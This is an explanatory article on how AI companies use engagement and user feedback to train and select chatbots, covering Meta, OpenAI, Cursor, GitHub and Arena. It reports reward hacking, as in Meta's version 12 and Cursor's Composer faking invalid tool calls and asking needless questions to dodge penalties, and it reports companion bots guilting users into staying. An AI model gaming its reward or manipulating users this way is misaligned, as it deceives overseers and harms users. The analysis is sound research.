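The version that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Avoiding replies that people wanted to regenerate doubled the gain in retention while barely lengthening conversations. One plausible explanation is that a cliffhanger can prolong a conversation without giving someone a reason to come back later, while a series of bad replies may drive them away. The star-rating results also suggest that avoiding bad replies matters more than pursuing the best ones. Predicting whether a reply would get at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by about 10%, but predicting four stars had no clear effect.

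The gain in retention grew roughly with the logarithm of time. If it started near zero on the first day, only about 57% of it would have appeared by day 7, so a week-long test could miss much of the effect.

This evidence comes from one entertainment app and a model that was weak even by 2023 standards. The paper also still has the placeholder "X%" where some results should be. The gap between the first two retention figures is about twice their combined margin of error, but the gap between the last two is within theirs, so the third version may not have been better than the second.

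A reward for continued conversation could also teach a chatbot to make leaving difficult. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a language model pose as a user of six companion apps, then sent a scripted goodbye and recorded the reply, repeating this 1,200 times. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user to answer questions, and some ignored the goodbye. The study does not show that engagement training caused these replies. They are the opposite of what Meta saw when it rewarded heart reactions, which made its models say goodbye too soon.

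### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta changed the weights of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of that model. Meta released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, about one a month.

For each version of the chat model, Meta sampled recent conversations, filtered out private and unsafe material, removed near-duplicates and limited any one character to 3% of the sample. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one, and Meta trained a reward model to predict their picks. It then trained the chat model on replies with high reward-model scores and used reinforcement learning to raise the chat model's scores further. Finally, it ran a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

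The main reward was therefore a paid person's opinion of what was engaging. The A/B test checked whether that opinion matched what users did, using two measures, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user chatted, so someone active on three days out of seven scores 0.43. Depth is the average amount of chatting among people who chatted at all.

Depth, the average number of messages per user, can fall even when a model improves. If 100 people send 50 messages each and a better model attracts ten more who send five each, the average falls from 50 to about 46, although the original users send as many messages as before. A model that drove away its most casual users would raise the average and appear to improve.

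The table shows Meta's results for the eight public versions. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which a reward model scored the new version higher than the old one. Meta trained one reward model on users' conversations and the other on its internal testers' conversations.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred by user-data reward model | Preferred by internal-data reward model |
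|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta says seven of the eight versions increased engagement. Seven did so on each measure separately, but only six increased both. Some of the gains had little to do with better conversation. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, and Meta attributes a 1.7% rise in breadth to that feature, which is the version's entire gain.

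For version 12, reinforcement learning produced replies that the user-data reward model scored very highly, yet people chatted less. Meta concluded that the model had exploited errors in the reward, and decided that a new version should win no more than 65% of the reward model's comparisons, and ideally about 60%. Meta's own figures give this limit little support, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and were among the most successful. The disagreement between the two reward models over version 12 was a clearer warning.

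The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in the next month's live chats about as well as random guessing. A fixed reward would have become a poor guide to engagement within a few releases, so Meta kept collecting new comparisons.

To guard against unwanted changes in style, the team also tracked length, emojis and stock phrases in its training data and in the model's replies. In one experiment, it hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during reinforcement learning because the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages. Before release, each version also had to pass automated safety checks and a review by people trying to provoke bad behaviour.

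Meta had models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. It rejected them as direct rewards partly because they could predict accurately from the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play, or from the user's existing good mood. Meta published no measure of whether people who chatted more were better off.

### Grok's silent rollout

xAI used live traffic to compare a new model with the old one. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company gradually gave preliminary versions of the model to more users between 1 and 14 November 2025 without announcing it. During those two weeks it ran blind comparisons on live traffic, in which Grok 4.1 beat the previous model 64.78% of the time.

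That is a large margin, but xAI did not publish how many comparisons there were, how it treated ties or whether users made all the judgments. The figure measures which answer people preferred, not whether they came back. In xAI's example, a user is grieving for a cat. The old model offers sympathy in a few sentences, while the new one writes a longer reply that ends with a heart. Readers may prefer the new reply for its insight, its warmth or just its length.

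During reinforcement learning, xAI rewarded the model using advanced AI models' judgments of its style, personality and helpfulness, not the live comparisons. xAI could then use the live comparisons to confirm that people agreed with the AI judges. But xAI tested several preliminary versions, and if engineers adjusted later ones in response to the results, users influenced the training as well. xAI did not say in its announcement whether engineers made such adjustments.

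### Three bits per release

A little information theory shows how much an A/B test can do on its own. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question that could equally well go either way. Picking one of eight candidates takes three such questions, so it supplies at most three bits:

log₂ 8 = 3

Suppose a quarter of all the models a team might build have a particular habit. If the team builds eight candidates, there is a 90% chance that at least one has the habit, and an A/B test that strongly favours the habit will then nearly always select a model with it. If only one possible model in a thousand has the habit, that chance falls to 0.8%, so the test will seldom have such a model to select.

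Random error reduces the three bits further. If the true differences between candidates are as large as the errors in measuring them, half of the winner's apparent lead is luck, on average, and a candidate that looks one percentage point better than the average is only half a point better.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each were the best of eight candidates, the five choices would supply up to 15 bits of information. If a personality requires five separate changes, and one candidate in eight has each change, the chance that a single model has all five is 1 in 32,768. If each release starts from the model chosen in the previous one and users favour every change, the chance of collecting all five in five releases is about 12%.

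Chai's app chose one of four candidate replies each time a user sent a message, which amounts to up to two bits of selection per reply. Eight replies could therefore involve more selection than a year of GPT-4o releases, but this selection affected only which replies users saw.

Choosing a winner from eight models provides at most three bits of information, but engineers also see how the other seven did, which groups of users liked them and how their training differed. They can use this to design the next reward. Meta, for example, ran an A/B test between two methods of reinforcement learning and adopted the one that increased breadth by 1.5%. It also found that training on prompts from recent conversations, instead of older ones, increased depth by 10.6%. If a team notices that people return more to warmer models, it can reward warmth in the next round, and reinforcement learning can then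 apply that hint from the A/B test to millions of answers.

### Five percent more daily users

By April 2025, OpenAI treated the share of users who came back daily or weekly as an important measure of the whole product's success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told them that this was controversial because staff had previously judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people.

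In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. One goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

A company can meet such a goal without retraining anything, by lowering prices, advertising or adding features. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it had introduced ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, in 171 countries since August 2025. No published evidence shows which model changes, if any, the 5% goal caused.

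Usage figures reportedly affected which model people got. GPT-5 came with a router, a system that sent harder questions to slower "reasoning" models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, Altman said the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. But a person familiar with the matter said it also reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI withdrew the router for free users, though the cost of running reasoning models may also have been a reason. If the source is right, users were less likely to return to a system designed to give them better answers, which fits Chai's finding that even one second of delay shortens conversations.

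### Do return visits show that a chatbot is useful?

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people finished what they came to do. It also checked whether they returned each day, week or month, as a sign that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI added that its interests match the user's because someone who gets real help is more likely to keep paying.

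The distinction between returning and staying is sensible, because people can return to a useful service without wanting to spend long on it. Chai's experiment supports OpenAI on this point, since the reward model that avoided unsatisfactory replies greatly increased retention but hardly lengthened conversations.

A count of daily users is also less dangerous than a count of hours, because it includes each person once a day, whether they send one message or 500. Somebody who already uses ChatGPT every day adds nothing to the total by using it longer, so a company that wants 5% more daily users has to attract occasional users.

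But people can return for reasons other than usefulness. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes a four-week experiment in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to text or different voices, and to personal or other kinds of conversation. Participants who spent longer on ChatGPT each day tended to have worse outcomes on measures including loneliness and emotional dependence. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, how much people used ChatGPT mattered more than whether they used voice mode.

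The researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so lonely people may have used ChatGPT more, and it might even have helped some of them. But the direction of cause matters less to OpenAI's argument than it might seem, because a return rate counts someone who opens ChatGPT every evening out of loneliness the same as someone who has found a good accounting tool.

Attachment can also make people want to return. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomised trials that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. People who were more distressed at being separated from the chatbot were more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. This link was slightly stronger when the chatbot had sought a relationship. The finding is a correlation and concerns stated intentions rather than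 actual visits, but it suggests that some people go back because being away is unpleasant.

Many of GPT-4o's last supporters still used it daily although newer models were available, and one told followers that "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it", according to Fortune (2026). Judged by return visits, they were among OpenAI's most satisfied customers, but officials found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

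Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, which is too few to affect an average much. A goal of 5% more daily users gives the company little reason to keep this group attached. But progress toward that goal would not show whether they were being harmed, and they also get any warmer personality introduced to attract everybody else.

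OpenAI took some steps that could reduce use. It added reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said in August 2025 that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. But it has not published a convincing test of its argument. Such a test would randomly give people different versions of ChatGPT and check months later whether the version with more return visits had also left them better informed or further along with their work.

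### When visits bring in advertising money

The argument that OpenAI's interests match its users' relied on subscriptions, because a subscriber pays the same for ten visits a month as for a hundred. Advertising changes this, because every extra conversation is another chance to show an ad.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads on ChatGPT's free and Go plans in the United States. It promised that ads would not influence answers and wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." That statement does not cover daily users or the number of conversations, and an increase in either could bring in more advertising money without longer sessions.

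Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on safety policy and on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned in February over the introduction of ads. She did not object to advertising itself but had deep reservations about the company's strategy (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In a New York Times essay, she wrote that OpenAI reportedly already optimised for daily users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic", as quoted in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*. Her role at OpenAI gives her opinion some weight, but here she was citing press reports, and by writing "likely" she presented the link to flattery as an inference.

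OpenAI said in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026) that its ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after their launch, and were helping to fund free access for more than a billion weekly users. That is about a dollar a year per weekly user, compared with $96 from a US Go subscriber. OpenAI therefore still has a much stronger financial reason to turn a free user into a subscriber than to show that person a few more ads.

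None of this shows that advertising has affected ChatGPT's training. Advertising could affect it without any advertiser influencing an answer if OpenAI released whichever candidate model brought free users back most often and then trained the next model to resemble it.

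## Are users' actions a better signal than their ratings?

Most people never rate anything, but their actions as they use a model give companies evidence about particular outputs. Programmers constantly accept or reject suggested code, undo edits and complain when a program crashes. People who use ordinary chatbots rephrase their questions or point out mistakes in their next message. A return visit is weak evidence about any one answer.

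### When it pays to suggest nothing

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, its Tab model predicts their next edit, which they can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on users' responses.

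Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The reward is then 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model scores better by suggesting nothing. Making no suggestion is often right, because even a perfect model could not always predict what a programmer will do next, and wrong guesses are distracting.

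Under these rewards, one acceptance makes up for three rejections. That ratio reflects the company's judgment about how much interruption people should put up with, which can't be determined from users' clicks. GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, seems to have chosen differently. According to a 2022 analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite, Copilot used a small separate model to score each situation and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to avoid poor suggestions.

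Cursor's training method requires data from the current version of the model, so the company must release each new version to users and collect fresh responses. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor receives about 33 million requests in two hours, whereas Meta's whole training run with heart reactions produced about five million graded answers.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The gain was fewer interruptions. If programmers had previously accepted 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

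### Accepted code and retained code

An acceptance rate counts a closing bracket the same as a difficult function. Under the simple reward above, a bracket with a 95% chance of acceptance earns 0.70 on average, while a 20-line function with a 40% chance earns 0.15. Cursor's actual reward takes the size of a suggestion into account.

GitHub also found that optimising Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, as it originally did, could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. It began to measure "accepted and retained characters" as well, which excludes code that a programmer accepts but soon deletes. A new model raised that measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. GitHub did not say how long a character must be kept to count as retained.

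In GitHub's account, it uses these measures mainly to decide whether to release a new model. The company tests a candidate on real programming tasks, has a language model score its suggestions and asks its own developers to try it. It then runs an A/B test and releases the candidate only if the improvements are statistically significant. During reinforcement learning, GitHub rewarded valid code, relevance and helpfulness. An early version trained this way wrote longer suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

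Programmers' own impressions might not have revealed the problem with acceptance rates. Ziegler (2022), a case study from GitHub, compared how productive Copilot users said they felt with their usage data. How often people accepted suggestions explained their sense of productivity better than how long the code lasted. In a survey, users of a model with a high acceptance rate would therefore tend to say it was helping, even if they later had to rewrite much of its code.

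The customer sessions that GitHub now trains on can include accepted or modified suggestions, the code around the cursor, file names and how people move through a project. A modified suggestion is especially informative because it contains the programmer's correction, while a rejection shows only that something was wrong. But GitHub doesn't train on sessions from business customers or from any project that an enterprise owns. Large companies maintain some programs for decades, so the data probably underrepresents code that has to last.

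### Composer's loopholes

Cursor's Composer is an agent, a model that carries out a task by reading files, running commands and editing code. Developers usually train such models in simulated environments. The computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the user giving the agent instructions is harder. Cursor therefore added training on real sessions, described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026).

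In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then checks the new version on a set of coding tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues still call the signal noisy and say that progress takes large batches.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor published no margins of error. The agent's replies also arrived 10.3% faster, which may have put users in a better mood.

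Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes during training. It reads files and runs commands by writing formatted requests called tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded sessions with invalid calls. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success on a hard task. Trying scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call removes the session from the data and so avoids the penalty. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had deliberately given the Tab model a way to avoid a penalty when it was unsure, but had given Composer one by accident. Cursor closed the loophole by counting invalid calls as failures.

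Composer also began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the code it wrote and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but Composer kept being rewarded for them whether or not the user needed to be asked. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. Meta's heart reward, which also didn't measure whether a question was needed, instead roughly halved the share of replies that ended with one.

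Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with cheating when its graders are real people who need their work done. A fake success that would raise the model's score in a simulation will annoy a programmer, but that annoyance discourages cheating only if it lowers the reward. Cursor noticed Composer's excessive questions by monitoring how often it edited code, a rate that the reward had failed to keep from falling.

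Users' sessions can also shape a model without anyone scoring them. Cursor and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor. The model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording how people and agents work with code, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. The model is also meant for finance, law and other office work, so programmers' habits may influence its answers to people who don't write code.

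### Complaints in the next message

Users give far more feedback in conversation than through feedback buttons. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025), a study from Meta, used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o labelled 26.5% of the messages as renewed attempts that contained feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail, and only 1.25% as expressing praise or satisfaction. By comparison, about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart.

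Most of this feedback asks for a change, so it should encourage flattery less than hearts do. Jin and colleagues also had a language model infer 5,000 users' preferences from their conversations. About 85% seemed to prefer a serious, formal tone, and only 5% a casual, friendly one. Some of this preference may reflect the formal documents people asked for, but it is very different from the cheerful personality that hearts produced.

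Follow-up messages are hard to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and tested whether GPT-4o-mini could find the feedback in them. Even with their improved instructions, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A stronger model would probably do better, but even people can't tell from messages like "make it shorter" whether the user is unhappy with the answer or just wants a second version.

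Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In conversations from Arena, many of the users who gave praise were trying to talk a model into harmful behaviour and praised it when it complied. A company that rewarded its model for all praise would therefore make it easier to misuse.

### Does the feedback make a better model?

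Liu et al. and Jin et al. both tried turning complaints into better training examples. They had a language model rewrite the answers users had complained about, either with the complaint shown to it or from scratch, and trained a small model on the results. The table compares the two methods, using conversations from WildChat. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between tests.

| Study and test | Before training | Rewritten from scratch | Rewritten using the complaint |
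|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Vicuna model, short questions (MT-Bench) | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Liu, Vicuna model, complex requests (WildBench) | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Liu, Mistral model, complex requests (WildBench) | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |
| Jin, real users' requests (WildChat UserEval) | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| Jin, instruction following (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Jin, difficult prompts (Arena-Hard) | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

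Meta's results look much more positive, but most of the improvement did not depend on users' complaints. On real users' requests, rewriting from scratch accounted for 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained. On the two standard tests, the complaints added about one point or less.

Meta also used a reward model to discard any rewrite that scored lower than the original, then filtered the rest for quality. Without this filtering, training on the complaints improved results by only 2.5 points on users' requests and 3.3 on the standard tests. Liu and colleagues trained on their rewrites without such a filter, which may explain much of the disagreement. Complaints seem useful mainly when a developer already has a good way to tell which ones to follow.

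Liu and colleagues offer another explanation for the losses on complex requests. If someone asks for a graph and then says, "Could you label the y-axis?", training on the corrected graph encourages the model to guess at unstated wishes. That helps with vague questions but may make the model follow detailed instructions less closely.

Meta also reported that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The feedback came from simulated users, who pointed out errors that human experts had already found in mathematical solutions. Their complaints were therefore far more reliable than those of real users, who may object to a correct step or miss a wrong one.

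Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on follow-up messages without a separate reward model. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, so the user repeats the instruction. The method shows the model this complaint alongside the original question and calculates how likely it would now be to write each word of its first answer:

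score of a word = ln(probability with the follow-up in view / original probability)

If the complaint reduces the probability of the unnecessary words from 60% to 6%, their score is ln(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes them less likely. The word "yes" keeps roughly the same probability, so the method can correct part of an answer, whereas a thumbs-down would penalize the whole answer.

After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, the Qwen3-8B model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a test of knowledge. A smaller version gained eight points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding questions. Most of these gains are modest, but they came from raw conversations that nobody had rated.

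However, the method depends on how the model reacts to complaints. If a user wrongly disputes a correct answer and the model tends to give in, the correct words will become less likely, and training will teach the model to give the wrong answer even when no one challenges it. The tests in the main results do not measure this. The risk is real, since GPT-5.4-mini often gave in to this kind of pressure in Naveed and Fain's tests.

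### Can AI judges recognise the improvement?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply directly to Liu and colleagues in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that the feedback works but AI judges often fail to notice. They planted errors in a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, for example by removing the condition from a command so that it would delete every user account instead of only the inactive ones. A large model fixed 86.3% of the errors when asked to improve the answers, and 95.6% when it also saw simulated feedback. For a small model, feedback raised the figure from 42.7% to 77.9%.

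The researchers then selected the cases in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the error. An AI judge comparing the large model's two versions chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. These cases were difficult and made up about a tenth of the total, but they are the ones where users have something to add. A company that used such a judge to decide which models to release could reject one that had learned from its users.

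The large model resolved 89% of users' complaints when given their real feedback and 70% without it. This result is weaker because an AI model judged whether complaints were resolved, and it agreed with human annotators only slightly more than expected by chance. Resolving a mistaken complaint also does not make an answer correct. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared rewritten answers without training a model on them, so they did not show that AI judges caused the losses Liu and colleagues found.

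They also found that only 48% of the feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a chatbot should remember this for that person, but training on it could lead the chatbot to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

### Does accepted code last?

Users have more reason to judge an answer on its merits when they ask for code than when they are having a conversation, because flattery doesn't make a program work and they may have to repair any bad code they accept. But they can judge only what they notice at the time, like someone rating an answer before trying its advice. A busy user could keep a faulty edit because the agent confidently reported that it had fixed the bug.

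Cursor tries to measure longer-term results with its "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's changes that remain in a user's code after fixed periods. It also has a language model read users' replies for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a pasted error report. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes using both measures in A/B tests of the harness, the instructions and tools that surround a model. It does not give Keep Rate figures, so outsiders cannot tell how long most of the agent's code lasts.

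Code can survive for reasons other than quality. A security hole can remain for years because nobody has found it, and code in an abandoned project stays because nobody edits it. Programmers also delete good code when they drop a feature. In a large A/B test, these deletions should affect both groups equally, but a hidden fault that makes code look finished would still count in a model's favour.

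The best available evidence on lasting quality is discouraging. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) examined open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up at first, but the effect soon faded. The code also became more complex and drew more warnings from automatic checking tools. Both increases persisted, and the study links them to the later slowdown. The paper also cites an analysis of 567 sets of changes written with Anthropic's Claude Code, of which project maintainers accepted 83.8%. High acceptance can therefore coexist with growing maintenance problems, although these results predate the agents of 2026 and do not track individual accepted lines.

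Training on live users makes this hard to fix, because Cursor wants each update to use data from the current version of the model. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, and the company can release a new version every five hours. If a fault takes a month to appear, Cursor may have released more than a hundred newer versions by then. Cursor could still use such faults to train a predictor of which code will last, and use its predictions as a reward. But that would reintroduce the weakness of every reward model, since Composer could learn to write code that gets a high score from the predictor but doesn't last.

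## How does a public leaderboard change the models that labs build?

Arena shows developers how the same people respond to their model and to a rival's, which Cursor and GitHub can't see from the use of their own tools. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or call it a tie. They learn the names only after voting. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

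### From votes to ratings

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one that developers use to train reward models. It gives each language model a single rating for all its answers, on a scale borrowed from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400))

If model A leads model B by 70 points, 10^(−70/400) is about 0.67, so A should win 1/1.67, or about 60%, of their comparisons. With a ten-point lead, A should win only 51.4%, so visitors may barely prefer the top model to the next few.

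The formula can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as both have been compared with some of the same other models. This works best when visitors keep asking similar questions, but their questions have changed. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited data from two million comparisons and found that the share of prompts in Russian had grown from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that Arena retired early keeps a rating based on older questions.

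Arena's visitors also differ from the public. Many are software developers. A sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

### What the style correction leaves in

Visitors reward formatting as well as content, as Movva and colleagues found. In August 2024, Arena introduced a correction called style control, which adds differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the formula. Arena's *FAQ* gives the ease of adding such features as one reason for using Bradley–Terry. In simplified form:

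P(A beats B) = σ(rA − rB + γ × style difference)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and γ measures how much style affects votes across all models. Because each model's answers vary in length, Arena can check whether a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual. It can then subtract that advantage without assuming that every model with long answers is bad.

When Arena published the method, length had by far the largest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gained 0.249 in log-odds, or about 43 Arena points, so it would win about 56% of the time if the two models were otherwise equal. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the corrected ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

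Style control adjusts only for the features it measures, so flattery, a confident tone, jokes and a willingness to answer harmful requests can still win votes. In July 2026, Arena added a ranking based on both votes and factual accuracy, which should help when a confident answer is wrong.

These corrections change the ranking but not the votes, so a developer that trains a reward model on Arena's votes gets visitors' original choices, including their preference for long answers, and has to make its own correction.

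### Who gets the data

Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena gives developers conversation data when it tests their unreleased models, "to help them improve their models". Under an earlier version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a developer received its model's rating and up to 20% of the votes. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also record every prompt that Arena sends it.

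Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. They based these estimates on how often each company's models appeared, so the figures measure access to data, not how much of it a company trained on.

The imbalance arose partly because Arena showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of comparisons, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena replied that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also objected that the paper's 8.8% share for open-source models left out open-weight ones such as Llama. Arena put the share for all open models at 40.9%, close to the 38.6% total from the paper's own categories, so the two sides mostly disagree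 about whether the distribution is fair.

Singh and colleagues also tested how much training on Arena data helps a model. They trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model from Cohere, an AI company, on the same number of examples, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of them. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

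| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26 percentage points, a relative increase of 112%. Singh and colleagues saw a risk of overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of one test and little else. Arena replied that the test was poor evidence about live votes because it used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge.

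That objection is fair. The flat MMLU scores don't prove overfitting either, because a model can get better at answering people's questions without learning new facts. But the experiment shows that a modest amount of training on Arena conversations can greatly change how a model answers Arena's prompts. And 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

In October 2026, Arena reported that training on five million of its votes, combined with rewards from written criteria, had raised the open image model FLUX.2-dev to second place in Arena's text-to-image ranking.

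### The best of 27

Developers can also use Arena to choose which model to release. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 comparisons and identified the makers of unnamed models, partly from the models' answers when asked who made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4 and ten from Google. Such answers are sometimes wrong, but Arena did not dispute the count in its point-by-point reply.

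If a company publishes only its best result, the rating will be partly luck. Suppose it tested 27 equally good variants. Each measured rating would differ from the true one by a random amount, whose typical size is called the standard error. The highest of the 27 ratings would be about two standard errors too high, on average.

After 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current policy, the standard error is roughly 2/√1000 on the formula's natural scale. One unit on that scale is about 174 Arena points, so the error is about 11 points. The luckiest variant would score about 22 points too high, or about 13 points too high with 3,000 votes.

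Singh and colleagues reported larger effects from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a boost of about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary. In Arena's own simulation of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes, the boost was about 11 points, close to what the calculation above predicts.

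The researchers also entered the same model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models in between. Arena pointed out that their margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company with many private entries can benefit from that noise, especially where models have similar scores.

New votes remove this luck, but not the advantage of choosing a variant that visitors really do prefer. If the true ratings of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 1,000 votes, the winner will appear about 46 points above average, and about 35 of those points will be real. Two versions of Cohere's Aya Vision 32B, both finalists in the company's internal tests, scored 1,097 and 1,059, so differences of this size are plausible.

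Arena regards this as a benefit, writing that "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." Whether users benefit depends on why the winning variant won. It might give more accurate answers, or be warmer and less likely to refuse a dangerous request. Choosing among 27 candidates supplies nearly five bits of selection, more than OpenAI would get from one A/B test of eight candidates. Arena's visitors also may not want the same things as the company's own users.

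Arena has adopted some of the researchers' proposals. It publishes a list of retired models. If it tested a model before release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It still lets developers test as many private variants as its systems can handle and withdraw them without publishing their scores. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and limit the number of private variants, such as to three at a time. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and would probably gain from such a limit.

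### Llama 4 and the lure of first place

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised an Arena rating that put its Maverick model in second place. The rated model was different from the one people could download. It was an experimental version tuned for conversation that gave long, chatty answers with many emojis.

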